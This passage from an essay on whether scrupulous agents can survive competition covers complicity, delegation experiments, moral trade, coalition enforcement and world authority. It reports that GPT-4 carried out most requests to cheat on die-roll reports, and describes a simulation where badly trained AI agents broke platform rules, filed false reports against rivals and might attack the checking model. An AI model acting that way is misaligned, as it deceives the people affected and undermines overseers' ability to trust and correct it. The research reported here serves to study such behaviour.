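A buyer who cares about the victims might still argue that refusing makes little difference. Suppose that if the honest company stopped buying the stolen ingredient and went back to paying the fee, other customers would take 70% of it. Refusing would then save the inventor $6 million a year instead of $20 million, and would cost the honest company $10 million.

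The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects this way of counting. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in it, even if their part made no difference. He discusses the firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that one crew's absence would hardly have mattered. On this view, a company that orders an ingredient knowing how the supplier makes it shares responsibility for the theft, even if another customer was waiting. A patient who buys the finished drug is less clearly taking part.

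Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The degree depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution could have mattered, what the contributor knew and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Helping can still be the right choice. One of their cases is the aid workers who fed refugees in camps controlled by people responsible for the Rwandan genocide.

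The honest company could adopt a stricter rule that forbids both stealing and knowingly buying what others have stolen. This would bring back its whole handicap of $20 a unit.

### Moneylenders and mercenaries

Medieval Christians had a rule of this kind about lending. The Church forbade them to charge interest, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial. Jewish law banned interest between Jews but allowed it on loans to outsiders. Many rulers let Jews lend money while shutting them out of other occupations.

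Thomas Aquinas argued that it was wrong for a Christian to persuade someone to lend at interest, but lawful to borrow for a good purpose from someone who already did so. A Christian could therefore borrow at interest without sinning only if someone else was willing to sin by lending.

Lending made some Jews rich but not powerful. When Aaron of Lincoln, one of the wealthiest men in England, died in 1186, Henry II seized his estate, and the crown set up an office to collect the debts owed to him. In York in 1190, a mob that included indebted landowners attacked the city's Jews, about 150 of whom died, and then burned the records of their loans. Edward I banned Jewish moneylending in 1275 and expelled the Jews in 1290. The kings could tax, rob or expel the lenders, so they took much of the gain from the loans. Christians also evaded their own ban on lending at interest, and Italian bankers wrote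 contracts that disguised the interest.

The balance of power is different when the forbidden service is fighting, because the hired fighters can turn on their employer. Machiavelli warned in *The Prince* that a capable mercenary captain can't be trusted, because he wants greatness for himself. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. After defeating the Venetians in 1448, he allied with them against Milan, and he became its duke in 1450. A pacifist group that hires others to defend it takes the same risk.

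### Hiring someone to be selfish

People behave worse when they can leave the decision to somebody else. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had some people repeatedly decide how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

One reason to delegate is that it deflects blame. In an experiment in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), a player divided 20 points among four people, choosing between a fair split of five each and an unfair one that gave nine each to the player and a partner and one each to the other two. The player could also leave the choice to the partner, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two people who stood to lose could then give up a point to take up to seven points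 from the others.

Players who chose the unfair split themselves drew an average punishment of 4.27 points. When they delegated and the partner chose it, the player drew 1.31 points and the partner drew 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56% of players delegated, compared with 17% when it wasn't. Delegating also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, while choosing either split directly earned less than five.

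The player most resembles a scrupulous agent in a version where they couldn't choose the unfair split themselves and could only be fair or delegate. In this version, 78% delegated, and they averaged 6.42 points, compared with 4.89 for those who were fair. After an unfair outcome, the players who had delegated received 1.53 points of punishment, hardly more than before, even though delegating was now the only way they could cause that outcome.

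If the public treats companies similarly, an honest company can outsource a forbidden act and keep most of its reputation. But the experimenters imposed the restriction on these players. A company that advertises its scruples and then pays others to violate them might look hypocritical and attract more blame.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied delegation to machines. People watched ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to hand the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

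| How people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Stating what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Choosing examples to train it on | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

More people asked for a lie when they didn't have to spell it out as explicitly. The last figure probably overstates the dishonesty, because only the extreme "maximize accuracy" setting counted as honest, so someone who turned the dial one notch without thinking of it as cheating still counted as a partial cheat.

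Instructions in ordinary language produced less cheating, and people didn't clearly ask for more of it from a machine than from a human. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, while human agents carried out only 42%, although they earned a bonus for complying. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the particular task reduced it most, but a person who wants the machine to cheat won't add that instruction.

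A human agent's conscience therefore limits how much wrongdoing people can outsource, and a more obedient machine weakens that limit. However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game about a danger the whole group shares.

### "Someone else will"

A buyer can also excuse a purchase by saying that the harm would happen anyway. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had people choose between taking money and saving a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be killed. Of those who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 and let the mouse die. When a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. The figure was 76% in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode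 moral values.

But people deciding alone chose once, while traders had ten rounds and counted as willing if they accepted a low price in any of them. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of choosing repeatedly. Their subjects could take money for themselves or let the experimenters pay for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many gave up the surgery for 10 Swiss francs or less.

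| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The difference came from repetition, and the market added little or nothing. About 60% of those who decided alone ten times changed their price at least once, so judging them by their worst round made them look less moral. Repetition is still a risk for a company that faces the same temptation every day, because it may need to give in only once.

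In these markets each person could trade only one unit, so a refusal could prevent a trade. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman let any one trader supply the whole market. Each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. There, 83% of people attempted trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively great harm, versus 16% when each could trade one unit and 32% when each could trade three. Yet people in that market considered such trades about as inappropriate as people in the other markets did.

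The same thing happened in groups made up only of people with middling scruples, so it wasn't caused by a few ruthless traders. People also traded more when they thought others would trade in their place. That excuse was at least plausible, since one trader without scruples could have made every trade the others refused.

A clear social norm may weaken the excuse. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, found that people didn't use the excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to use it when no norm existed. The published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), says more cautiously that the data are consistent with a norm having this effect. In the vaccine experiment, most participants knew that others would disapprove, which suggests that a norm isn't always enough.

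### Paying others to abstain

A scrupulous agent can pay others not to commit the forbidden act instead of paying for it. This is one form of what Ord calls moral trade, which is trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. In Ord's main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares about poverty. She gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return he becomes a vegetarian. She could also pay people to stop eating meat.

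Moral trade can even work between opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. If the donations would cancel out, both do better by giving the money to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can still work if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each then sees the two political donations together as worth $500 to their own side, so sending the $2,000 to Oxfam is better if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

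Such bargains work best when the other party loses little by abstaining. Paul already likes many vegetarian dishes, but the honest company's rival gains $20 million a year by not paying the inventor's fee on its own drugs. The rival would want at least that much to start paying the fee, and the honest company makes only $10 million. Such a payment would also widen the honest company's handicap, because the money would go to a competitor.

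Richer parties can afford to pay others for restraint. In 1987 the group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected parts of the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since then.

If a rival knows that the honest company pays for restraint, it has a reason to threaten thefts it never planned, or to take the money and steal in secret. In surveys of about 4,300 Americans, Pelc found that large majorities were open to moral trades over party politics and abortion, but their main practical worry was credibility. People who judged acts by their consequences were more open to these trades than people who reasoned from moral rules. The people most likely to hold side constraints may therefore be among the least willing to buy restraint from others.

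### When the supplier sets the terms

If the honest company always buys the stolen ingredient, it keeps its rule but the inventor still gets nothing. We can test whether a constraint protects anybody by comparing what the victims lose with it and without it. By that test, the company's rule protects nobody while the supplier is in business. It would protect the inventor again if the supplier closed and the company went back to paying the fee.

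Buying the ingredient can also make the company dependent on its supplier. Suppose the company shuts its own plant, so that making the ingredient again would cost $130 a unit. A sole supplier can then raise the price from $90 to just under $110 and take nearly all the profit, leaving the company worse off than if it had never outsourced the theft.

When a scruple is widespread, fewer people will do the work it forbids, and those who will can charge more. Ziegler and colleagues cite research by Schneider, Brun and Weber in which morally questionable work came to pay a premium and people sorted themselves into jobs accordingly.

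The opposite policy is to refuse to trade with those who do what the agent won't. In one outcome of Ao and Wu's model, cooperators stop losing ground because everyone refuses to deal with users of unconstrained AI. A group that won't create servile minds could likewise refuse to buy what they produce.

If the honest company stops buying the ingredient from its rival at $95, it loses $5 million a year and the rival loses $15 million. At any price above $90, refusing to buy makes the honest company poorer but slows its loss of share.

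## Can a coalition hold every competitor to the same constraints?

An honest drug company that stops buying stolen ingredients only slows its rival down, but a coalition of honest companies that controls most of the industry might end the theft. Christiano pointed out that a large majority can stop an unscrupulous AI instead of matching its methods. Commenting on his post, Wei Dai added that if matching those methods proves too hard, it may make more sense to get governments to prevent such an AI from arising.

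If a rule binds every competitor equally, it handicaps none of them. In the earlier example, the honest company made $10 million a year and its rival made $30 million, because only the honest company paid the inventor's $20 million fee. If both pay, both make $10 million and neither gains market share. Suppose enforcing the rule costs each of them another $1 million. Both then make $9 million, but a third company outside the agreement that steals the process makes $30 million. The members trail it by $21 million, whereas the honest company trailed its rival by $20 million without an agreement. An agreement that leaves out one competitor can therefore leave its members further behind than no agreement would.

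### Making violations unprofitable

A company that cares only about money will obey the rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from violating it

The thief gains $20 million a year. If inspectors catch it in one year out of four, the penalty has to exceed $80 million to deter the theft. As with the fines for lying, that may be more than the company can pay, so the coalition could instead refuse to trade with it. If an honest company would make $10 million a year in the coalition's markets, ten years of exclusion costs the thief $100 million. Inspectors then need to catch it in only a little more than one year out of five.

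The coalition's scruples limit how it can enforce the rule. It can't send investigators disguised as customers if it won't deceive anyone, or destroy a weapons plant before the owner uses the weapons if it won't strike first. It can still inspect members who agree to inspection, publish what it finds and stop trading with violators.

### Who pays to punish?

Everyone who keeps the rule gains when somebody punishes a violator, but the punisher bears the cost. Suppose suing a violator costs $1 million and would be worth $500,000 to each of ten honest companies. Together the ten companies would gain $5 million, but none of them would profit from suing alone. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, so companies that behave well but never punish can exploit them.

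In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) studied this problem with a computer simulation of 20 agents. When an agent broke the rule, it gained 3 points and each of the others lost 1. Any agent that saw the violation could give up 2 points to take 9 from the violator. The more successful strategies spread to the next generation. Axelrod concluded that the rule would usually collapse, because agents that left the punishing to others did better than those that punished.

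He then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Any agent that noticed another ignoring a violation could now punish it, which took 9 points from the punished agent and 2 from the punisher. The rule survived in all five runs of 100 generations.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The rule was almost always in force after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed, partly because agents obeyed it so well. When nearly everyone obeys, the few remaining violations are the hardest to see, so an agent that ignores one is unlikely to be noticed either. If all 18 other agents would punish this neglect, the agent loses, on average, 162 points multiplied by the chance that each of them notices. An agent that punishes a violation loses 2 points, so it does better by ignoring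 the violation when that chance is below about 1.2%.

Raising the reward for breaking the rule from 3 points to 10 made the rule survive in almost every run. Agents took slightly bigger risks, which gave the others more violations to punish and made it easier to spot agents who failed to punish them. When Galan and Izquierdo instead divided by ten both the points an agent lost by punishing such a failure and the points the punished agent lost, which they considered more realistic, the rule collapsed quickly.

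The agents in this model had to decide for themselves whether to punish each violation. A real coalition can charge dues and hire inspectors, and a member that hasn't paid its dues is much easier to spot than one that overlooked a violation. But members may make the same mistake by cutting the inspectors' budget after years without a scandal.

Punishers can also limit the harm to themselves by acting together. In *Co-ordinated punishment and evolution*, the blogger Dienekes (2010) compares a model by Robert Boyd and colleagues to a sheriff's posse. One person who goes after a gang of criminals will probably die, but a large group is more likely to succeed, with less risk to each member. In the model, coordinated punishment can spread even when it starts out rare, so a coalition needn't begin with a majority.

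Punishment can also enforce a bad rule, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) point out in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. If companies punish any company that gives its digital workers a rest, and any that fails to join in the punishment, each company does best by working them without a break, even if every company would make more money under the opposite rule.

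### Clubs that charge outsiders

Countries can tax imports from a country that ignores their rule, even though they can't fine its government. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed climate clubs, whose members would put a price on carbon emissions and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. In his model, agreements without penalties either stayed small or achieved very little, while modest tariffs could hold together a large group that cut emissions substantially.

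Suppose a country saves $2 billion a year by ignoring a club's rule. It exports $100 billion of goods a year, and the club's 5% tariff on nonmembers costs it 5 cents for every dollar it sells to members. If the club buys 20% of its exports, the tariff costs $1 billion and the country stays out. If the club buys 60%, the tariff costs $3 billion and the country joins. The tipping point is 40%. The club struggles to recruit below that share, but above it each new member makes staying out more expensive for the countries still outside.

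The same calculation determines whether members leave. A single country has no reason to quit a club that buys 60% of its exports, but if several large members quit together and that share drops to 35%, the rest may follow. A 5% tariff would also be too small if following the rule cost the country $6 billion a year, even with every other country in the club.

The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest working example, though narrower than Nordhaus's plan. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and the amount depends on the emissions from making them. Suppose a tonne of steel costs €600 to make and releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a carbon price of €80, a European steelmaker without free permits pays €760 in total. The border charge adds the same €160 to a tonne of imported steel made with the same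 emissions.

That removes the European company's handicap within Europe. If both companies sell their steel in Africa, the European one still pays €760 and its competitor €600. A foreign company can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and its dirtiest elsewhere, which avoids the charge without reducing emissions. However, importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, so a foreign government that introduces a carbon price can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which exports a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market.

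Tariffs also raise prices for the club's own customers, so members are tempted to let some imports through. The United States has dealt with a similar problem in its sanctions on Iran by threatening foreign banks that handle Iranian business. This metanorm between countries works because most banks need access to dollars. Few other governments could make the same threat.

### Hidden violations

A club can only punish violations it knows about. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons for two decades under a treaty that had no inspections. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses technology that might help detect violations, including reliable lie detectors and cryptographic methods that prove a fact about a weapon without revealing its design.

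He also describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how such methods can fail. Contestants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament treaty, which had to compare each warhead with a trusted one and report only whether they matched. They tried to hide a flaw in the code from expert readers. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material, so a country could have claimed credit for destroying fake warheads while keeping real ones.

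When a coalition catches a member cheating, it still has to collect the penalty. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for members to deposit money in advance and lose it if they cheat. If cheating is worth $2 billion and the chance of detection is 40%, a deposit of more than $5 billion makes the expected loss larger than the gain. A member can't refuse to pay a fine out of money it has already handed over, but all the members have to trust whoever holds the deposits.

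By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no inspections or penalties as part of their talks on AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. An incident channel could help each side learn about accidents, but without inspections or penalties, neither has much assurance that the other will hold back.

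### Acting before the violators outgrow the coalition

A coalition that starts with 99% of all resources can lose its advantage if it waits. Suppose it can enforce its rule only while it is at least three times as large as the violators. By the share arithmetic used earlier, violators who grow one percentage point a year faster than the coalition reach a third of its size after about 350 years, and those who grow ten points faster do so after 35. If their holdings double every month relative to the coalition's, the coalition has five months to act, or one month if the violation stays hidden for the first four.

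The Industrial Revolution is a slower example of the same thing. Assadi notes that it raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. If a forbidden technology speeds up growth that much, the countries that ban it will find the ban harder to enforce each year.

A coalition may be unable to constrain every competitor even if it is much larger than they are. Assadi suggests that a group with 5% of the world economy and nuclear weapons could have considerable leverage over the other 95%. The coalition could still refuse to trade with such a group, but it could safely use force only before the group had the weapons.

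### Enforcement among AI agents

AI agents that work on the same platform can report one another's violations, which costs much less than hiring inspectors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulated settings: advertising on social media, competing to answer users' questions, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each setting were cooperative. The other half had either been told to win at all costs or been trained on harmful material unrelated to the task, such as bad medical advice.

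Under the simplest system, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The badly trained agents broke the rules more often and also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. In the advertising and question-answering settings, the platform removed the good agents almost as fast as the bad ones.

In the fishing simulation, the same badly trained agents mostly told the truth. An agent that takes too many fish leaves fewer for everyone, so even a selfish neighbour gains by reporting the real offender. Assadi describes a similar arrangement in Alanya, Turkey, where licensed fishers drew lots for numbered spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. A coalition can therefore get useful reports even from unscrupulous members when a violation harms those members. It should expect fewer such reports when the victims are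 outsiders or miserable digital minds.

Having a small AI model check each report improved the results in all 12 versions of the experiment. Removing agents for filing false reports was less reliable, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes. In one version, it did worse than removing agents at random.

The most consistent system, which ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 versions, kept a reliability score for each agent and weighted each false report more heavily than the last. Every agent starts at two-thirds. If true and false reports count equally, an agent with ten of each scores 52%, so it can keep lying as long as it mixes in some true reports. If the first false report counts three times as much as a true one, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on, the same record scores about 7%. Reports from low-scoring agents then need support from others before the platform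 looks into them.

These results show that a platform can make its reporting system hard to abuse. This matters for a coalition because an unscrupulous company could abuse its courts in the same way to harm honest competitors. But the results don't show who would punish violators without a platform. On the platform, the other agents lost nothing when one was removed, and no agent could resist removal or move elsewhere. Ye and Steinhardt also note that a sophisticated agent might attack the model that checks the reports.

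### One authority for the whole world

Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could control the long-run effects of competition. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce.

Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban as a way to protect conscious minds from competition with cheaper unconscious ones. If unconscious workers earn their owners 5% a year and conscious ones earn 4.5%, a 10% tax on the first group's returns makes the two returns equal. Owners can still use unconscious workers for tasks where their advantage is greater, so the tax preserves more of the benefit of using them than a ban would.

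A country that does this alone will fall behind. Suppose it keeps half its wealth in conscious workers and half in unconscious ones and grows at 4.75% a year, while its neighbour uses only unconscious workers and grows at 5%. If the two start equal, the first country's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 1% in about 1,800 years. The tax ends the competition between workers inside the country, but the country still has to compete with its neighbour, a problem a singleton doesn't have.

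Assadi is less certain that a single authority is necessary. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming, which left early farmers more malnourished and diseased than foragers but let them feed larger populations and take the foragers' land. Three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for each group to ignore its competitors.

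If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who puts them at 70%, 70% and 60% should give an evolutionary future at least a 29% chance. To get the minimum below 1%, a person has to be about 78% confident in each safeguard. Assadi offers no estimates of his own and argues only that it would be a serious mistake to rule the possibility out.

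The formula gives a minimum only if competition is decisive without the safeguards. That is doubtful for constraints that earn enough trust to make up for the disadvantage they impose, or that slow their holders by only one part in a trillion, but more plausible for rules that protect beings with nothing to offer in return. Assadi also stresses that an evolutionary future needn't be bad, since his definition concerns only whether anyone chose it.

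### The danger of stopping competition

An authority that can stop everyone from lying or running miserable minds can also stop them from criticising it. Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Such a regime would have no better-run neighbour to lose to. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that stagnation might make such a regime more stable, because rulers find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threaten them.

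Carlsmith worries that people compare unrestrained competition with their favourite version of control, when they may get a much worse one. The authority in control might be incompetent or totalitarian, or it might behave like a medieval guild that keeps better competitors out. Stopping locust-like values would also mean preventing some agents from existing or growing before they had harmed anyone. Carlsmith compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least for locust-like values.

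The danger depends partly on how much the authority has to control. A world body that only inspects weapons plants and computing centres needs far less power than one that decides which values people may pass on to their children. But a narrow body might miss slower threats, such as a gradual loss of interest in honesty. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote coordination between separate powers than to promote a world government. Separate powers can leave an agreement that turns oppressive, but this also makes the agreement easier to break.

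### Rivals out of reach

Once people settle other stars, an authority on Earth may be unable to catch violators who have moved ahead on the frontier Hanson describes. Bostrom proposes instilling in colonists, before they leave, a desire to follow the basic laws. One of those laws would require each colony to pass this desire on to any colony it founded. The singleton could postpone settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

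Bostrom adds that safety checks should improve over time, so that the chance of a colony rebelling approaches zero. That may not be enough, because the expected number of rebellions in each generation falls only if the chance of rebellion drops faster than the number of new colonies grows. If the number of new colonies doubles each generation while each one's chance of rebelling halves, the expected number of rebellions stays the same.

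No authority can prepare alien civilisations in this way. Assadi notes that the problem of competition returns every time civilisations from different planets meet, and he sets it aside to keep his paper manageable. When an audience member asked Carlsmith whether a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to aliens that hadn't, he agreed that it would lose or end up in a wasteful arms race if the aliens were fully grown power-maximisers. But he guesses that life is so rare that we may never meet aliens.

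If aliens do exist, the harm depends on what the coalition has restrained. Suppose two civilisations start a billion light-years apart and both expand at almost the speed of light. If one spends a million years agreeing on rules before it leaves, the meeting point moves half a million light-years towards it, so it loses only 0.1% of the 500 million light-years it would otherwise have covered. A permanent speed limit could do much more harm, including between neighbouring colonies.

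Military weakness could be even worse, unless defence in space is easy. A coalition could forbid its members to attack one another and still keep a strong common defence against outsiders. But if suffering minds designed better weapons than happy ones, a ban on creating suffering minds would put the coalition at a disadvantage against outsiders, however well it enforced the ban on its own members.
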